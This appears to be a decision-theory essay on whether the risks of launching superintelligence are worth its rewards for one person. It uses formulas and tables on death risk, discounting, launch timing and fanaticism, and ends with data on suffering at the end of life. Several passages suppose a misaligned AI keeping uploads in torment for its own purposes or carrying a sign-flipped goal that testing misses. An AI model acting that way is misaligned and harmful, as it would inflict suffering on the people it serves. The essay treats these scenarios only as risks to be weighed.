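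If several bad outcomes are possible, a person can work out the equivalent death risk of each and add them up. For example, a 3% chance of three months of hunger followed by death, with the S of 0.5 worked out earlier, is equivalent to a 3.001% risk of death. A short, miserable ending is hardly worse than a quick one in this calculation, because nearly all the loss comes from missing the 1,400 years. Comfortable captivity can be included too, although it isn't worse than death. If it lasts 1,400 years at a weight of 0.3, the person loses 70% of the value of success, so a 10% chance of it is equivalent to a 7% risk of death.

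Someone who puts the chance of "doom" at 25% may already be including fates worse than death, in which case the formula would count those fates twice. To avoid this, they should either subtract w from the 25% before using the formula or add only w × S/1400 to the 25%.

Solving the model for S shows how bad the worse fate would have to be to make the gamble a bad one. With a 25% chance of death and a one-in-800 chance of the worse fate, S has to exceed about 807,000, which is 1,400 years at a weight of −576. If the chance of the worse fate is one in 80,000, the weight has to be below about −58,000. Most people who accepted the lower probability would therefore still favour the gamble on these assumptions. At one in 800, the choice depends on whether a year of torment could be several hundred times as bad as an ordinary good year is good, and sensible people could disagree about that.

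### Why a smaller prize lowers tolerance

Suppose superintelligence leaves ageing untouched, and success gives only 60 years instead of 1,400. The break-even probability becomes

w = (20 − 60x) / (60 + S).

With a 25% chance of death and an S of 14,000, the break-even chance of the worse fate is 5/14,060, or 0.036%. With the longer life it was 6.6%, about 184 times as high. The threshold is lower because the gamble's average gain over ordinary life has shrunk from 1,010 years to five, while the worse fate is as bad as before.

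The comparison is a little unfair, because medicine that can't extend a good life probably can't extend a captive's life either. If both lives last T years and the bad one has a weight of −k, the formula becomes

w = (1 − x − 40/T) / (1 + k).

For a weight of −10 and a 25% chance of death, the break-even probability of a fate worse than death is 0.76% if the good and bad lives both last 60 years, 6.6% if both last 1,400, and 6.8% if both last a million. Extending both lives from 1,400 years to the enormous lifespans that uploads might have therefore barely changes the answer. The gamble gets much worse if only the bad life is extended, which might happen if an AI kept uploads running for its own purposes while people with good outcomes remained biological.

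With a 25% chance of death, 40 years of ordinary life, 1,400 years after success and an S of 140,000, the break-even probability is 0.71%. Changing one input at a time from this baseline shows which inputs matter most.

| Input changed | Break-even w at a lower value | Break-even w at a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 0.86% (at 10%) | 0.47% (at 50%) |
| Years of ordinary life | 0.73% (at 20) | 0.70% (at 60) |
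| Years after success | 0.19% (at 400) | 2.6% (at 5,000) |
| Badness of the worse fate, S | 6.6% (at 14,000) | 0.072% (at 1.4 million) |

Raising the chance of death from 10% to 50% lowers the break-even probability by less than half. The chance of death becomes important only when it is high enough to make the gamble nearly a bad one by itself. At a 90% chance of death, the break-even probability is 0.07%.

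### Discounting distant years

The figures so far don't discount the future. For a life with a constant yearly death risk m and a yearly discount rate ρ, the total value is 1/(m + ρ) good years. At a discount rate of 3%, success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 good years, instead of 1,400, and ordinary life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2.

Discounting also gives a finite weight to a fate that never ends. At a 3% rate, a loss of k good years every year, forever, adds up to k/0.03, or about 33.3 × k, and about 95% of that total comes from the first century. Without discounting, the sum has no limit, so any chance of such a fate, however small, would outweigh everything else.

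With a 25% chance of death, the break-even probability for an endless fate is

w = (0.75 × 32.6 − 18.2) / (32.6 + 33.3k).

This comes to about 1.7% if each year is 10 times as bad as a good year is good, and 0.19% if it is 100 times as bad. Bostrom also uses discount rates of 1.5% and 5%, which give the results below.

| Yearly discount | Highest tolerable chance of death, if nothing is worse than death | Break-even w, endless fate at −10 | Break-even w, endless fate at −100 |
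|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 61% | 3.1% | 0.34% |
| 3% | 44% | 1.7% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.66% | 0.072% |

Discounting can raise or lower a person's tolerance. For a fate of 1,400 years at −10, it lowers the break-even probability from 6.6% to about 1.7%, because it removes most of the value of a long good life. For 140,000 years at −10, where S is 1.4 million, it raises the break-even probability from 0.072% to 1.7%. For someone who discounts at 3%, the severity of the first few decades matters most, and whether the ordeal then continues for centuries or forever makes little difference.

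Once discounting has made the extra years less valuable, a better life after success greatly raises the break-even probabilities. If life becomes twice as good, as Bostrom assumes in several of his models, they rise from 1.7% to 7.7% and from 0.19% to 0.90% at a 3% discount rate.

Age also matters more with discounting. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds for the risk of death, but a person of 85 could face as long an ordeal as a person of 25 if life-extending technology worked on both. At a 3% discount rate, someone with five years left has a break-even probability of 5.5% for an endless fate at −10, about three times the figure for someone with 40 years left. Without discounting, and with an S of 140,000, the same difference in age moves the break-even probability only from 0.71%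 to 0.74%.

Whether people should discount their own suffering is a separate question. At a discount rate of 3% a year, agony a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as agony today, though it would hurt just as much. A person who finds that unacceptable for pain should probably not discount distant happiness either, and would then use the undiscounted figures.

### When extra years are worth less

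A person might care equally about every period of their life and still think that the thousandth extra year adds less than the tenth. Bostrom models this by making the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. In his central case, which draws on studies in health economics, value is proportional to length raised to the power 0.74, so a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life instead of 35 times. This lowers the highest tolerable chance of death from 97.1% to 92.8% if there is no time discounting.

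The effect on worse fates is larger, and its direction depends on how the person treats bad years. Bostrom's formula covers only positive totals, so it doesn't specify how to treat bad years. The table compares the options at a 25% chance of death.

| How the person counts additional years | Break-even w, S = 14,000 | Break-even w, S = 140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts in full | 6.6% | 0.71% |
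| Additional good years count for less, bad ones in full | 2.6% | 0.27% |
| Additional good and bad years both count for less | 10.4% | 2.2% |

The middle option values each unit of S at the average worth of a year in a 40-year life. It is the most plausible of the three for someone who feels that good years have diminishing value. Good years may lose value as people run out of things they want to do, but pain doesn't depend on novelty. People might also get used to their situation, but S already accounts for that, so reducing it again would count adaptation twice.

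Many people seem to value extra years even less than this. A blogger on the economics website Econlib (2008) imagined being offered a gamble between eternal life at one's current age and instant, painless death. The blogger could not easily accept less than a one-in-three chance of winning, mainly because of the people who would be left behind, but a 50% chance held little appeal even on purely selfish grounds. In a later Econlib post (2018), the writer suspected that almost nobody would take a 50% chance of eternity, and found this puzzling because the diminishing value of extra years did not seem enough to explain it. One reader replied that they would flip the coin at age 90, or maybe 85.

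Someone who is exactly undecided at a 50% chance of death values eternal life at twice the life they have left, or 80 years for a person with 40 remaining. If success is worth only 80 years, a 25% chance of death leaves an advantage of 20 years, and the break-even probability at an S of 14,000 falls to 0.14%. Haggstrom guesses that most people would be even more reluctant. He expects that if they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would reject the question with an expletive instead of naming 20% or even 1%. If those reactions reflect what people want for themselves, the chance of death may rule out the gamble even without worse fates. But the reactions could also come from concern for others, from disbelief that such a long life is possible, or from the normal fear of dying soon, which may have little to do with how much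 a person would enjoy life after 400.

### How long to wait

A person could also delay the launch to give safety research time to lower the risks, and Bostrom works out how long to wait. The yearly death risks before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, are again 1/40 and 1/1400. Safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining AI risk each year, so the risk after t years is its starting value times (1 − g)ᵗ. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people may die before it happens.

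With p₀ as the initial chance of catastrophe and r = −ln(1 − g), the wait that gives the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If this is negative, launching at once is best. The formula includes worse fates if p₀ is replaced with x + w × (1 + S/1400), which is the chance of death plus the equivalent death risk. The rest of the formula stays the same as long as safety work lowers x and w at the same rate.

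Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the combined risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% if yearly safety progress is 10%. At that point, the person's risk of dying before the launch starts to exceed the risk that another year of research would remove.

Suppose the initial chance of death is 20%. With no fates worse than death, the combined risk is just above the threshold and the best wait is 0.7 years. If w is 0.1% and S is 140,000, the combined risk starts at 30.1% and the best wait is 4.6 years. If w rises to 1%, the combined risk starts at 121% and the best wait is 17.8 years. In that last case, launching immediately would be worse than certain death, but launching eventually is still better than never launching, because the risk keeps falling.

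A person with a yearly death risk of 1/40 has about a 36% chance of dying during a 17.8-year wait, but choosing the wrong date can be worse. The table gives the expected number of good years for each date under each value of w.

| Initial chance of the worse fate | Launch after 0.7 years | Launch after 4.6 years | Launch after 17.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,121 | 1,099 | 885 |
| 0.1% | 991 | 1,021 | 871 |
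| 1% | −174 | 318 | 745 |

If no worse fate is possible, waiting 4.6 years instead of 0.7 loses only 22 years out of 1,121. A commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly calculated that, with these inputs, a person willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could wait 11 years. If w is really 1%, however, launching after 0.7 years has an expected value 919 years lower than launching at the best date. Someone unsure whether w is nearer zero or 1% should therefore lean towards the longer wait.

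Discounting makes the best waits somewhat longer. At a 3% discount rate, and with an endless fate weighted at −100, they are 2.6 years with no chance of the worse fate, 6.6 years if w is 0.1% and 19.9 years if w is 1%. Faster safety progress shortens the waits, and its effect is stronger. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the undiscounted waits for the same three values of w are 2.6, 3.2 and 5.2 years, so even a 1% chance of the worse fate adds less than three years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, and the same goes for these. The speed of safety progress is a guess, because nobody has measured how a year of research changes the chance of a catastrophe.

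### If safety work lowers the two risks at different speeds

Research need not reduce the chance of death and the chance of a worse fate equally fast. For instance, checks against a reversed goal might be easy to add, while better alignment would do little to stop a cruel ruler from using an obedient AI. Progress could even raise w for a while by making near misses more likely.

With separate rates, the best launch date is the one at which

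(m₀ + r₁) × X + (m₀ + r₂) × W = m₀ − m₁.

Here X is the current chance of death, W is the current equivalent death risk of the worse fate, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which these two risks fall. In every case in the table, the chance of death starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and S is 140,000. Only the assumptions about w vary.

| Yearly change in the chance of the worse fate | Best wait if w starts at 0.1% | Best wait if w starts at 1% |
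|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 4.8 years | 12.1 years |
| Falls 10% | 4.6 years | 17.8 years |
| Falls 5% | 3.6 years | 24.2 years |
| Stays the same | 1.7 years | Never launch |
| Rises 5% a year for ten years, then falls 10% a year | Launch now | 31.1 years |

When w starts at 0.1%, slower progress against the worse fate shortens the best wait, because the gamble is already a good one and waiting reduces the risk by less. When w starts at 1%, slower progress lengthens the wait, because launching would be disastrous until the chance of the worse fate has fallen a long way. If that chance never falls, its equivalent death risk stays at 101%, above the 97.1% limit, so the person should always prefer ordinary mortality.

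The assumption of equal rates therefore matters a lot. Without it, the 4.6-year wait could shrink to nothing, and the 17.8-year wait could become permanent. A single percentage for "safety progress" is too crude, because a self-interested person would want to know whether research lowers w as well as x. At an S of 140,000, removing 0.1 percentage points from w would do them as much good as removing 10.1 from x.

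Testing may not reveal which of these situations the world is in. In one of Bostrom's later models, developers can test a finished system repeatedly before launching it, and the chance that it fails any one test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. He notes that such tests can identify clearly terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would fail 20% of the time, and adding a 0.1% chance of a worse fate would raise that to 20.1%. Developers would need an enormous number of tests to notice the difference, though at an S of 140,000 the added risk is equivalent to another 10 percentage points of death risk. General safety tests would be of little use for finding that added risk, so developers would have to look for the particular faults that could cause it, such as a goal with the wrong sign.

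## Dealing with tiny probabilities of extreme suffering

With a 25% chance of death and no chance of a fate worse than death, the AI gamble is worth 1,010 good years more than ordinary mortality. By the break-even formula, a fate worse than death with probability w cancels that advantage when S reaches 1,010/w − 1,400. A one-in-a-million chance of such a fate therefore makes the gamble bad if S exceeds about a billion good years, and a one-in-a-trillion chance does so if S exceeds about a quadrillion. If S has no upper limit, any probability above zero can make the gamble bad.

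Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting an enormous possible gain or loss decide a choice, however small its probability. It matters here because nobody can show that w is exactly zero. A fanatic could ignore nearly everything known about AI and consider only the most extreme things it might do.

Infinite outcomes make the problem worse. If a person sees some chance that the gamble leads to endless happiness and some chance that it leads to endless torment, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This is true whether the chances are 99% happiness and 1% torment or the reverse. Discounting future years would make both totals finite, but a person who rejects discounting cannot rank these gambles by expected value.

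### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should bet on the existence of God. If God exists, believers gain endless happiness, and if not, they lose only a little. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. A common objection is that there might be a god who punishes people for making this bet. Belief and disbelief could then each lead to infinite reward or punishment, so the calculation no longer favours belief.

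The AI version has the same weakness. Someone who rejects the gamble because it might lead to endless torment can also imagine that rejecting it would lead to the same outcome, perhaps because a cruel group builds AI in secret after everyone else has stopped.

Pascal's mugging involves only finite payoffs. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells the story, which Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he should pay. If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. The same reasoning applies if the stranger threatens suffering instead of promising happiness.

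One reply is that a claim becomes less likely as it becomes more extreme. Suppose an AI is only a twentieth as likely to keep someone in torment for ten times as long. Each tenfold increase in length then adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total stays finite. This drop in probability may be realistic for the first few centuries, when accidents, rivals or a change of plan could end the torment. But an AI secure enough to hold someone for a million years could probably do so for ten million, so the probability might then fall much more slowly than the suffering grows.

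### A series of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the problem is hard to avoid. In their story, the devil offers a dying person a series of trades, each for ten times as many happy years at a slightly lower probability. They add that the same puzzle arises for years of suffering, and their numbers also work in reverse.

Suppose someone has a less than one in a billion trillion chance of suffering 10^50,000 years of torment. The devil offers to divide the number of years by ten if the person accepts a probability about 0.1% higher in relative terms, such as 1 in 999 instead of 1 in 1,000. Each such trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them, the person faces one year of torment for certain.

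Someone who makes every trade is a fanatic, who accepts a guaranteed year of torment to remove a risk that was practically zero. Refusing a trade means risking ten times as much suffering to avoid a tiny increase in the probability of suffering, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series is not. That abandons transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People who abandon it can end up paying for a series of swaps that returns them to where they started.

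### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts every trade of a certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. His main example is a donor who can either save one life for certain by buying bednets or fund physics research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. He argues for this by working out what else people would have to believe if they rejected fanaticism, without assuming that they should maximise expected value.

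They would have to refuse a trade somewhere in a series like the devil's, which Wilkinson admits may seem a minor drawback. They would also face one of two other problems. Suppose some certain benefit is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of any other benefit, however large. If the one-in-a-billion chance can still beat a smaller certain benefit, multiplying all the amounts in that comparison by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the structure of the choice is the same. If it can't beat any certain benefit, there must be two almost identical probabilities somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

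Wilkinson then considers uncertainty about events that the choice cannot affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone counts that as part of the total value of the world. If their uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. A principle that is very hard to deny then implies that the long shot is better. So people who reject fanaticism must sometimes choose differently depending on how uncertain they are about ancient Egypt.

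Wilkinson's last case replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. Someone could spend years removing the uncertainty, and they know in advance that they will no longer prefer the long shot, whatever they learn. Until they do the research, however, they have to prefer it. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

These last two arguments are much weaker for a self-interested person, who counts only their own life. If they are weighing 40 certain years against a one-in-a-billion chance, the kind of uncertainty Wilkinson describes would have to span about 40 billion years, and nobody is that unsure how much happiness their own past has contained.

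The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism on the grounds that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of bets because the results average out, but a person makes too few decisions to be likely to win a one-in-a-billion bet. Wilkinson accepts that this looks like a good reason to reject fanaticism in self-interested choices, and defends fanaticism mainly for moral ones.

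Fanaticism also has trouble with lotteries whose expected suffering is infinite. In one such lottery, you toss a coin until it lands heads, then suffer for 2 years if that took one toss, 4 years if it took two, 8 years if it took three, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected total, so the total is infinite. A fanatic must think that facing this lottery is worse than any amount of suffering it could produce, so every possible result would be good news. Drawing on work by the philosophers Russell and Isaacs, Kosonen shows that if fanaticism is true, two principles that support an argument like Wilkinson's contradict each other. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

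Even a fanatic might still accept the AI gamble, because unlimited happiness can outweigh everything else in an expected value calculation, just as unlimited suffering can. In one of Kosonen's stories, Satan offers Pascal a practically certain billion years of torment for everyone on Earth, with a minuscule chance of creating an enormous number of happy planets. Pascal works out the expected value and accepts. By the same reasoning, a self-interested fanatic should take the AI gamble even if torment were almost certain, as long as the remaining chance led to a good enough life. The decision would depend on comparing the best and worst possible outcomes, which are the ones people know least about.

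### Putting a limit on how bad a life can be

A person could avoid fanaticism by deciding that the badness of a life has a limit. For example, if the limit is C, a fate with an uncapped badness of S could count as

C × S / (C + S).

For small S this is close to S, and for very large S it approaches C. The table uses a limit of one million good years and a 25% chance of death.

| Badness without a limit, S | Badness with the limit | Break-even w |
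|---|---|---|
| 140,000 | 122,807 | 0.81% |
| 1.4 million | 583,333 | 0.17% |
| 100 million | 990,099 | 0.102% |
| 200 million | 995,025 | 0.101% |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 | 0.101% |

With this limit, even an endless fate can make the gamble bad only if its probability is above about 0.1%. The earlier estimate of one in 800 is high enough, but one in 80,000 is not. The lower estimate would matter only if the limit were above about 81 million good years, so the choice of limit may determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

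The limit also has strange results. Increasing S from one trillion to two trillion adds only half a good year to the capped badness. Suppose this person faces a trillion years' worth of suffering if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. They would agree to double the suffering in return for one extra good year if the coin landed tails. They would also refuse some of the devil's trades, such as a cut in S from ten billion to one billion that made the ordeal 0.1% more likely.

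Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is such a limit, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also object that limits make choices depend on things nobody can change. If the limit applies to a whole life, further torment hardly counts for someone who has already suffered enormously. Applying the limit only to the future avoids this, but then a stretch of suffering counts for less while the suffering before it is still to come, and for more once that earlier suffering is over.

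A limit on utility is easier to defend for one person's life than for the world as a whole. A brain of fixed size can presumably feel only so much at once, and after millions of years, a being with different memories and character might no longer be the same person. But an AI could enlarge an upload or preserve its memories, so neither argument establishes a particular limit. The best general argument comes from decision theory. As Kosonen notes, the standard proofs that rational people maximise expected utility also require utility to have upper and lower limits, though they don't establish what those limits are.

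### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early 18th century. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks people should do this, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks they may but don't have to.

People who ignore tiny probabilities have to decide where to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man of his time would die within a day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily death risks of men aged 47 and 37. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, though he lets people choose their own within reason.

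| Chance of the worse fate | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,200 | Count it | Count it | Count it |
| 1 in 80,000 | Ignore it | Count it | Count it |
| 1 in a billion | Ignore it | Ignore it | Count it |

If S is a billion, a one-in-80,000 chance has an expected loss of 12,500 good years, far more than the gamble's advantage of 1,010. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore that chance and accept the gamble, while someone using Condorcet's lower threshold would reject it. Monton's threshold hardly helps, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance can still decide the choice if S is large enough.

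Any threshold also leads to an odd refusal in the devil's series. With Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, the person ignores 10^9,206 years of torment because the probability is just below the threshold. The next trade would remove nine-tenths of those years but raise the probability just above the threshold, so the person refuses it.

Kosonen also objects that the result can depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who lists a thousand equally likely kinds of torment separately turns a one-in-800 chance of torment into a thousand chances of one in 800,000, and might then ignore them all. They can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of every outcome at least as bad as a given one before comparing the total with the threshold. Another objection is that a simple threshold treats two options as equally good when they differ only in a tiny added chance of disaster.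 Using the ignored probabilities to break ties deals with that case, but not with every similar one.

The most serious objection to ignoring small probabilities is that it can lead people to choose a plan they will later want to abandon. In Kosonen's example, a person who ignores probabilities below 2% would refuse an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. But suppose the bet has only a 2% chance of going ahead, and they get $1 if it doesn't. The chance of the loss is now 1%, so they ignore it and prefer this arrangement to one that gives them nothing in place of the bet. If the bet does go ahead, they want to back out.

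The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of developing a fault, and the fault has an even chance of leading to torment. The overall risk is one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, so a person using that threshold would pay nothing today for a switch to turn off a faulty system. Once the fault appeared, they would give almost anything for the same switch.

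Ignored risks can also build up. If developers launch 1,000 systems and each independently has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing the worse fate, the combined risk is about 4.9%. Someone who assesses the launches one at a time would ignore the entire risk. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly warns in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses small chances of affecting humanity's long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

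Another defence of the threshold depends on where a probability comes from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. The chance of fifty tails in a row is an example of the first. The one-in-80,000 estimate is an example of the second, because it comes from multiplying several guesses. A person might reasonably give such a number little weight. But uncertainty doesn't make the true risk zero, and the risk could equally be one in 800.

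### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people reject the idea of weighing extreme suffering against happiness. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant said they would rather not exist than live through 100 years of the worst possible suffering followed by any number of years of the greatest possible pleasure. They had been through long periods they considered far worse than not existing, but had also known extraordinary pleasure, were now happy, and feared death. They added that influential people tend to have little experience of extreme suffering, so public discussion gives it too little weight.

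This testimony deserves respect, because people who have never felt such pain probably underestimate it. But it can't establish that no amount of happiness would outweigh such pain, since nobody has experienced happiness lasting thousands of years. Someone in agony may also be willing to give up anything for relief, even if that isn't their considered judgement about their life as a whole. Another participant replied that evolution has made people much better at imagining great pain than great pleasure.

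A series of slightly milder pains presents a more difficult problem. A year of the worst torment seems less bad than ten years of torment 1% milder. Those ten years seem less bad than a century of torment another 1% milder, and so on. After several hundred steps, the pain is no worse than a faint ache, but it lasts unimaginably long. Most people would accept a faint ache as part of an otherwise wonderful life, however long both lasted. If enough happiness can outweigh the ache, and the ache is worse than the year of torment, enough happiness can outweigh the torment too.

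To resist this, a defender has to reject one of the comparisons. Perhaps pain beyond some point leaves people unable to think, hope or care about anything else, and no amount of milder pain is as bad. This isn't absurd, since Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has no natural boundary between high and low, while the structure of well-being is more mysterious. But the defender would have to explain why happiness could outweigh centuries of pain just below the boundary but not a minute of pain just above it.

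Even someone who accepts the view can't simply reject the AI gamble, because ordinary mortality also carries some chance of extreme suffering. They have to compare the two probabilities. Suppose the chance is one in 800 with the gamble. If it is one in 500 without the gamble, they should prefer the gamble, even if success would bring only a modest life. If it is one in 1,000 without the gamble, they should prefer ordinary mortality, even if success would bring a million wonderful years.

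They also have to compare how long the suffering lasts. A century of extreme pain is worse than a day of it, so a small chance of the century could outweigh a large chance of the day. If the suffering could last any length of time, fanaticism returns within the category of extreme suffering. The philosopher Mitchell Barrington discusses combining this kind of view with a rule that ignores very small probabilities. That stops the person from sacrificing anything to reduce minute risks, but the combined view also has the problems with thresholds.

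### Whether the best lives are as good as the worst are bad

People who do allow happiness to outweigh suffering still have to decide how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. A pleasant hour can easily outweigh a second's pain from a burn, but it is hard to think of any pleasure as intense as the worst pain. A plausible evolutionary explanation is that an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a moment, while a single meal or mating rarely makes as much difference, so pain needs to be more urgent than pleasure.

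That explanation applies to the brains people have now. An AI able to redesign brains for torment could also redesign them for happiness, and a successful AI would have strong reason to do so. A fair comparison shouldn't assume that a hostile AI would use all its powers while a friendly one would provide only years of pleasant 21st-century life. But nobody knows whether any possible brain could feel happiness as good as agony is bad.

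The next table shows how much this matters. Both lives last 1,400 years, the bad one has a quality weight of −100, and the chance of death is 25%.

| Quality weight after success | Break-even w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71% |
| 10 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 37.5% |

If extreme happiness can be as good as torment is bad, a self-interested person could accept more than a one-in-three chance of the worse fate. Assumptions about happiness therefore matter as much as assumptions about torment, though frightened people tend to think only about torment.

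In the same LessWrong discussion, the person who would rather not exist than endure a century of torment had also argued that the worst experiences are far worse than the best are good. The participant who mentioned evolution replied that the odds more than make up for this. They assumed a one-in-a-million chance of endless torture by AI, and guessed that the worst pain is at most 100 times as bad as the best experiences are good. Multiplying the two gives one in 10,000. They compared this with a 50% chance of a very good future, and concluded that expected happiness was 5,000 times as great as expected suffering.

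This argument depends mainly on the one-in-a-million probability of torment, because changing it affects the result much more than changing the other numbers. The chance of a good future can at most double, and raising the pain ratio from 100 to 1,000 would still leave happiness ahead by 500 to one.

| Chance of torment | Expected happiness divided by expected suffering |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5,000 |
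| 1 in 80,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 800 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 |

On the same assumptions, the participant's later estimate of about one in a hundred reverses the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the good and bad futures last equally long.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives a reason to distrust such lopsided results. Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. The article also forecasts more happiness than suffering, if extreme forms of each count equally. But it argues that a ratio this high would need an enormous amount of evidence, because the people estimating it may have overlooked something or used the wrong model.

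That caution also applies to very small estimates of personal risk. Suppose someone estimates the chance of torment at one in a billion, based on their best argument, but allows a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the real risk is one in 10,000. Their overall estimate should then be about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure.

### Signs that a calculation has gone wrong

A calculation doesn't settle anything if its conclusion flips when an invented probability changes by a factor of ten. With a 25% chance of death and an S of 1.4 million, the AI gamble is bad if the chance of the worse fate is one in 800, and good if it is one in 8,000. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a factor of ten. A person facing the gamble should therefore regard the choice as undecided, rather than pick whichever number supports what they already feared or hoped.

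Another warning sign is that S grows whenever w shrinks. Someone might begin by fearing centuries of torment, learn that it is less likely than they thought, and start worrying about millions of years instead, in effect playing Pascal's mugger against themselves. It helps to fix the length and severity of the fate first, then estimate its probability, and revise either only when new evidence appears.

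A calculation is also suspect if it includes extreme possibilities on only one side. If it includes endless torment but not endless happiness, or assigns a tiny chance of disaster to the gamble but none to ordinary mortality, its conclusion is built into its assumptions.

The clearest sign that the reasoning has gone wrong is a calculation that seems to justify something drastic and irreversible. Nobody should harm themselves because of a number that they or a stranger online made up. Anyone whose reasoning starts to point that way should stop calculating and talk to someone they trust, a doctor, or a crisis line.

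## Checking what the alternative contains and what follows for action

### Suffering in ordinary dying

The calculations so far treat ordinary mortality as 40 good years followed by a death worth zero. But many people's last months are much worse than that, and a fair comparison must include them.

Some of the best figures come from Sweden, where care staff fill in a questionnaire after a patient dies. *Pain prevalence and pain relief in end-of-life care* (Hedman, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) analysed 315,000 deaths from cancer, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease and dementia. Staff reported severe pain at some point in the last week for 35% of the cancer patients and 17% to 21% of the others. About three-quarters of all patients had some pain. Of those, 78% got complete relief, nearly all the rest got partial relief, and 0.2% got none.

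The true figures may be somewhat higher. *Pain at the end of life in patients with cancer* (2026), by Slotman, Hedman and colleagues, covers 215,317 cancer deaths from the same register. Staff had used a proper pain scale for only 57% of these patients, and severe pain was 5–10% more common among those assessed with one. But the Swedish data leave out most unexpected deaths, many of which are quick.

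Bereaved relatives in England and Wales describe something similar. *Time to care* (Johansson, Pask and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,179 of them about deaths that were not sudden. About 35% said pain had affected the dying person severely or overwhelmingly in the last week, and 40% said the same of breathlessness. The survey did not ask whether these symptoms eased. In Japan, *High prevalence of severe pain is associated with low opioid availability* reports that 38% of people who died of cancer had severe to intolerable pain in their last 30 days.

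Most of the world has less pain relief than these countries. Researchers call suffering from illness "serious health-related suffering" when it requires palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2025) cites an estimate that over 61 million people experienced at least 6 billion days of it in 2015, an average of roughly 100 days each. Of the people who died that year, 45% needed palliative care, according to figures in *Estimation of the demand for palliative care in a hospital*. By 2021, over 73 million people had serious health-related suffering, and TecScience reports that 80% of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. *Towards opioid access without excess* attributes unrelieved pain in those countries largely to poor access to opioids.

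Dementia is also common, with a lifetime risk from age 55 of 43% in *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, which follows groups of older Americans. Half of the diagnoses came after age 88, so many of these people would die before their dementia became advanced. In the Swedish register, about 20% of those who died of dementia had severe pain in their last week. Most people with advanced dementia can no longer describe pain, so staff judge it from behaviour and may miss some. Whether such a life is worse than death depends partly on the theory of welfare, since a confused person may still be calm and enjoy company.

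| Outcome | One person's chance | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain in the last week | 17–35%, depending on the disease (Sweden) | Hours to weeks |
| Serious health-related suffering before death | 45% (worldwide, 2015) | Around 100 days |
| Dementia of any severity | 43% from age 55 (United States) | Years, with the advanced stage often lasting one or two |
| Fate worse than death under misaligned AI | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 800, from largely invented inputs | Months to centuries, or longer |

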